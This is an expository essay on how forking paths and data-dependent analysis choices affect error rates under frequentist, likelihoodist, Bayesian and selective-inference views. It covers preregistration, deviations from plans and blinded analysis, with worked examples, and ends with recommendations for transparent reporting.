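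The ratio of 4.8 for the coin does not have this protection if the researcher chose 0.75 because nine of the 12 tosses were heads. In 12 tosses of a fair coin, the ratio averages 1 for an alternative fixed in advance but about 5 for the best-fitting alternative. So forking paths can mislead a likelihoodist too, when the data determine which alternative to compare with the null hypothesis.

### Bayesians and forking paths

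Bayesians start with a *prior*, a probability distribution for their beliefs about θ before seeing the data, and use the likelihood to update it. With a prior that treats all values of θ as equally likely, nine heads and three tails leave a 4.6 percent chance that the coin favours tails, whichever plan the researcher followed.

The same reasoning applies to the researcher who tests the larger of two z scores. A Bayesian who knows that the scores were 1.96 and 1.5 already knows which was larger, so learning that the researcher chose it adds nothing. The Bayesian doesn't need to ask what the researcher would have tested if the scores had been reversed.

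The prior also offers some protection against stopping at a convenient moment. In the example with 169 observations, suppose a Bayesian compares a true value of zero with a range of other values, weighted by a bell curve centred on zero with the standard deviation of a single observation. The data then favour zero by about 1.9 to 1, although the ordinary p-value is 0.05. This happens because the Bayesian has to count the many values in the range that predict the data badly, as well as the one that fits best.

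But selection can still affect the conclusion through the prior. Suppose a result is 16 times as probable if an effect is real as if it is not. If the effect had a 50 percent chance of being real beforehand, it now has a 94 percent chance. If it was one of many unlikely effects, each with a 5 percent chance, it now has a 46 percent chance. A search does not change these numbers, but a researcher who thinks of a hypothesis only after seeing the data may find it hard to judge how unlikely it would have seemed beforehand, and may use 50 percent when 5 percent would have been more honest.

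Some Bayesians also let the study's design determine the prior, to avoid relying on personal opinion. Under Jeffreys's rule, a common way of doing this, the posterior mean of θ for the coin is 0.73 if the plan was to toss 12 times and 0.76 if it was to stop at the third tail. This difference violates the likelihood principle, though only slightly here. Mayo quotes a Bayesian textbook whose authors say they "have to live with" some such violations.

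The most serious problem arises when readers do not see all the data. Suppose a laboratory repeats a study of one drug until the estimated effect is more than two standard errors above zero, then publishes only the last study, with an estimate of 2.5 standard errors. If this were the only study, the estimate would be 23 times as probable under a true effect of that size as under no effect. But a useless drug would also have produced a publishable estimate eventually. Allowing for the unpublished studies reduces the ratio to 0.75, which slightly favours no effect.

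If the laboratory ran only one study, and would have published nothing had the estimate been below 2, the ratio is still 23 for a reader who knew that the study was taking place. This is because the laboratory's rule does not affect the probability of reporting 2.5. The selection-conditional p-value is 0.27 for both laboratories, but a Bayesian treats them differently because only the first has hidden data about the drug.

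## What each reading implies for preregistration and reporting

Readers can allow for hidden results only if they can find out about them. One way is *preregistration*, in which researchers file a time-stamped plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they see the data. Before anyone collects data for a *registered report*, a journal also reviews the plan and commits to publishing the results.

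Suppose the self-esteem researcher had preregistered a rule to take logs of the scores if their skewness exceeds 2, and otherwise leave them unchanged. The skewness turns out to be 2.4, so the researcher takes logs and gets p = 0.03.

| Position | What to do about p = 0.03 | Does the plan matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin in 2017 | Compare it with 0.025 instead of 0.05, because the rule allows two tests | No, the same correction applies without a plan |
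| Gelman and Loken | Work out how often the whole rule would give a result this significant, and correct if the answer is more than 3 percent | Yes, it states what the researcher would have done with other data |
| Mayo and Cox | Leave it alone, because skewness guided the choice and significance did not | Yes, as evidence of the researcher's reason |
| Selective inference | Recalculate it using only samples with skewness above 2 | Yes, it defines those samples |
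| Rubin since 2024 | Leave it alone, because it is correct for the reported test | No |

Gelman and Loken would rather not calculate p-values, but their argument implies the calculation in the table. If skewness is unrelated to the result and both tests have their nominal error rates, every position except Rubin's 2017 position allows the researcher to report 0.03 without adjustment.

The rule still leaves forks in the analysis, because it does not specify whether to measure skewness in all the scores together or separately for men and women, whether to remove outliers first, or what to do with scores of zero, which have no logarithm. Rubin's 2025 article mentions a proposal to preregister computer code that runs the whole analysis automatically, which would force the researcher to settle these details.

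### Recording a fork

Advocates of preregistration often advise researchers to include a decision tree when the analysis will depend on the data. Rubin argued in 2017 that this would raise the error rate just as much as an unrecorded rule, because the tree still leads to different tests in different samples.

He is right that writing a rule down does not change its error rate. A researcher could preregister a plan to measure two independent outcomes and test whichever shows the larger effect, and the error rate would still be 9.75 percent. But a neutral rule, one whose choices are unrelated to the results, may already have an error rate of 5 percent, in which case there is no excess error for preregistration to correct.

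A written rule also lets people calculate the right correction. For the larger of two outcomes, the cutoff that gives a 5 percent error rate is 1 − √0.95, or 0.0253, so Rubin's 0.025 is almost exact. For a neutral rule, the same correction would halve the error rate to 2.5 percent and reduce the power of a typical two-sided test from 80 percent to about 71 percent. Without a plan, readers may not know which case applies.

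A researcher can keep the choice of test from depending on the data by registering one analysis to use whatever the sample looks like. Rubin warns that this may prevent them from cleaning the data, dropping unreliable questionnaire items or meeting a test's assumptions. That is a real drawback, but sometimes one test suits all the likely samples. Someone worried about unequal variances can register Welch's t test, which allows for them, instead of planning to switch to it if the variances differ.

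### Sensitivity analyses and changes of philosophy

Rubin assessed four remedies in 2017. He thought that preregistration and sensitivity analysis worked against p-hacking but not against neutral forks. He preferred the other two, adjusting the significance level and abandoning the Neyman-Pearson approach.

In a *sensitivity analysis*, the researcher also reports the result of the analysis they did not choose. Rubin imagines p = 0.003 with logged scores and p = 0.030 with raw scores. He points out that 0.030 is not significant at the adjusted level of 0.025, though the researcher might call the finding robust.

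This objection conflicts with the principles he set out later. A researcher who claims a robust finding only when both tests are significant is making an intersection-union inference, which has an error rate of at most 5 percent without adjustment.

Rubin also objects that the test on raw scores may be unsuitable for skewed data. This is a good reason to be careful when the two tests disagree, since a long tail could hide a real difference. Finally, he objects that a sensitivity analysis covers only the sample at hand and not the long run. But it still shows readers how much the choice mattered here. If the raw scores give p = 0.04, taking logs made little difference. If they give p = 0.40, readers have good reason to ask for evidence that skewness determined the choice.

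Researchers who abandon the Neyman-Pearson approach give up its fixed error rate, but they still need to disclose their analyses. Rubin suggests that followers of Fisher should interpret a p-value in light of, among other things, how many tests the researcher ran on the hypothesis and what the sensitivity analyses found. They can't do that if the report omits this information.

His other alternative is Bayesian statistics. Mayo, on her blog Error Statistics, sees a tension between preregistration and any approach that ignores error rates when interpreting results. She quotes the likelihoodist Richard Royall, who thought the probability of misleading evidence was relevant to planning a study but not to interpreting it afterwards. Someone with that view could still use a preregistered plan to check whether any results are missing.

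### Blinded analysis

Researchers can also choose an analysis without seeing their main results. Nosek and colleagues suggested two ways to do this, hiding the names of variables and registering twice. In the second, which Rubin describes, researchers preregister their checks for outliers, skewness and so on, run only those checks, and then register the final test before running it. Rubin thought neutral forks would remain under either method, but Posch and Proschan showed that these forks are harmless for a permutation test if the researcher can't see who belongs to which group.

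The blinding has to hide the size of the gap between the groups, however. If a colleague only renames men and women "group A" and "group B", the researcher can still see which version of the analysis produces the larger gap. A two-sided test counts a gap in either direction, so renaming the groups does not protect against p-hacking. The colleague needs to remove the group column or shuffle it. With two registrations, the time stamps show when the researcher filed each plan but not what they had looked at by then.

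### Departures from the plan

Rubin cites reviews from five fields in which, on average, about three quarters of preregistered studies departed from their plans at least once. In psychology, the estimates range from 59 to 93 percent.

In *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans*, the economists Reca Sarfati and Vod Vilfort treat an unplanned result as selective reporting. They ask researchers to state the *deviation set*, all the possible data that would have led them to report that result. Researchers then calculate a confidence interval using only samples in that set and report it beside the conventional one.

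In one of their simplest cases, a researcher has a planned and an unplanned estimate, each with a standard error of 1. The researcher always reports the planned estimate, but reports the unplanned one only if the planned one is at least 1.96. Suppose the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the planned one is 2.2 and the unplanned one is 2.5. The ordinary one-sided p-value for 2.5 is 0.006.

To correct it, we hold fixed the part of the planned estimate that is unrelated to the unplanned one. The planned estimate then falls by 0.5 whenever the unplanned one falls by 1. It is only 0.24 above its cutoff, so it would drop below 1.96 if the unplanned estimate fell by more than 0.24/0.5, or 0.48. The researcher would therefore have reported the unplanned estimate only if it was at least 2.02, and the corrected p-value is

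P(Y ≥ 2.5 | Y ≥ 2.02) = 0.0062 / 0.0217 = 0.29.

The correction shrinks quickly as the planned estimate moves away from its cutoff.

| Planned estimate | Lowest unplanned estimate the researcher would have reported | Corrected p-value | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 2.02 | 0.29 | −5.3 to 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.018 | 0.2 to 4.5 |
| 4 | −1.58 | 0.007 | 0.5 to 4.5 |

The conventional interval is 0.5 to 4.5 in every row. It would also need no correction if the two estimates were uncorrelated.

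Sarfati and Vilfort apply the method to an experiment by Pedro Bessone and colleagues on sleep among workers in Chennai. Some workers received one of two treatments to help them sleep longer at night, some received nap breaks, and some received both. Bessone and colleagues planned to estimate a separate effect for each combination. After seeing the results, they also pooled the groups and estimated one overall effect of naps on an index of work, well-being and cognition. The conventional 95 percent interval for this effect was 0.031 to 0.182.

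One reason for pooling was that naps had similar effects with and without the night treatments. Conditioning on this leaves the interval unchanged, because the data were far from the point where the effects would have looked different. Another reason was that neither night treatment had a significant effect on its own. Conditioning on that too gives an interval of −0.0001 to 0.184, which just includes zero.

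This assumes that "significant" meant the 5 percent level. At the 1 percent level the interval is 0.025 to 0.182, and at the 10 percent level it is −0.041 to 0.186. So whether the interval excludes zero depends on what Bessone and colleagues would have done with slightly different data.

Researchers need no correction if they would have reported the result whatever the data showed, or if their reason for departing from the plan is independent of the new estimate. For instance, they might change the analysis after a pilot study on different people.

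Researchers have to describe the deviation set after seeing the data, and they may be mistaken or dishonest. Sarfati and Vilfort prove that no useful method can guarantee correct intervals if researchers can state any deviation set. They suggest that journals agree on a default cutoff, such as the 5 percent level, and that researchers show how the interval changes with the cutoff.

### Does preregistration help readers judge severity?

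*When and How to Deviate from a Preregistration* (Lakens, 2024) accepts that researchers can have good reasons to depart from a plan, such as missing information or a violated assumption. It recommends judging each departure by its effect on the severity of the test and the validity of the inference. In another 2024 paper, which Mayo quotes on Error Statistics, Lakens and colleagues argue that preregistration lets other scientists check whether a researcher's decisions made the test less severe. They say research on scientific practice supports this.

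Rubin replied in 2025 that preregistration does not help readers judge severity, even as Mayo defines it, if researchers may depart from their plans. Suppose a researcher registers Student's t test, finds unequal variances and switches to Welch's. Severity depends on how the procedure would perform on other samples, and those would lead to other unplanned departures. Nobody can list them all, so the error rate cannot be calculated. Mayo says that severity is low when nobody can assess it, but readers could have reached that conclusion without a preregistered plan. Rubin applies this argument even to a study that followed its plan exactly, if the researcher would have departed from it when necessary.

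He doesn't think conditioning on the test actually run solves the problem. If the study were repeated with Welch's test, the data would sometimes be surprising in new ways. The researcher would have to either forbid further changes, which contradicts the reason for the first change, or allow them, which would make the analysis depend on the data again.

Rubin's own example shows that an additional test doesn't always raise the error rate, as this argument assumes it does. When the two groups are the same size, Student's and Welch's tests give the same t value, and Welch's p-value is never smaller than Student's. Switching to Welch's test can't make the result more significant, so it can't raise the error rate above that of always using Student's test.

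A plan can also help readers who can't calculate an exact error rate. If it fixed the outcome, the groups and the exclusions, and the researcher changed only the assumption about variances, readers have only that change to examine. Lakens suggests they consider which other analyses would have been defensible and what those would have shown. Rubin says this overlooks the analysis choices that other samples might have prompted, but readers can still judge whether such a departure from the plan would tend to favour significant results.

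Rubin's case is stronger when researchers do not disclose how they departed from their preregistered plans. According to *Best Laid Plans*, a guide to reporting such departures, psychologists either do not report most of them or report them unsystematically. Rubin adds in a 2026 article that readers cannot tell from a plan whether someone tried two departures and reported only the one that worked.

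That article also argues that error rates give no reason to preregister, because they depend only on the claim the researcher reports. Rubin would rather rely on critics, who could ask about tests that the researcher never considered and a plan would omit. But a reviewer who asks why a study tested only green jelly beans will get a more reliable answer from a plan that lists all 20 colours.

In August 2026, Mayo sided with Lakens on the blog Error Statistics, though she does not think a severe test has to be planned. When someone dented her Camaro, she looked for a car with a tail fin that matched the dent. The dent both suggested the hypothesis and supported it, but the test was still severe because the dent could hardly have had that shape unless that kind of tail fin had made it. Mayo sees preregistration as one way to show that a test was severe, and thinks researchers can sometimes show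 this without it.

### What to report

A report can serve readers who disagree about the reference set if it includes:

- the rule for choosing the analysis, in enough detail for someone else to program it
- when the researcher settled on the rule, and whether they had seen the groups separately by then
- every test of the same question, including failed tests and the planned test if the researcher replaced it
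- the result on the path not taken
- for unplanned results, the deviation set
- the data and code, if privacy allows.

With these, a reader can estimate all three error rates in one simulation. Suppose they generate 10,000 samples from a population that resembles the data but has no difference between men and women, and 2,000 of the samples have skewness above 2. The t test on logged scores is significant in 500 of the 10,000 samples, including 160 of the 2,000 skewed ones. The t test on raw scores is significant in 400 of the other 8,000.

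| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-test | 500 / 10,000 | 5% |
| Selection-conditional | 160 / 2,000 | 8% |
| Overall | (160 + 400) / 10,000 | 5.6% |

If the researcher can't say what would have led them to leave the scores alone, the reader can still calculate the fixed-test rate but has to guess a rule to calculate the other two rates.
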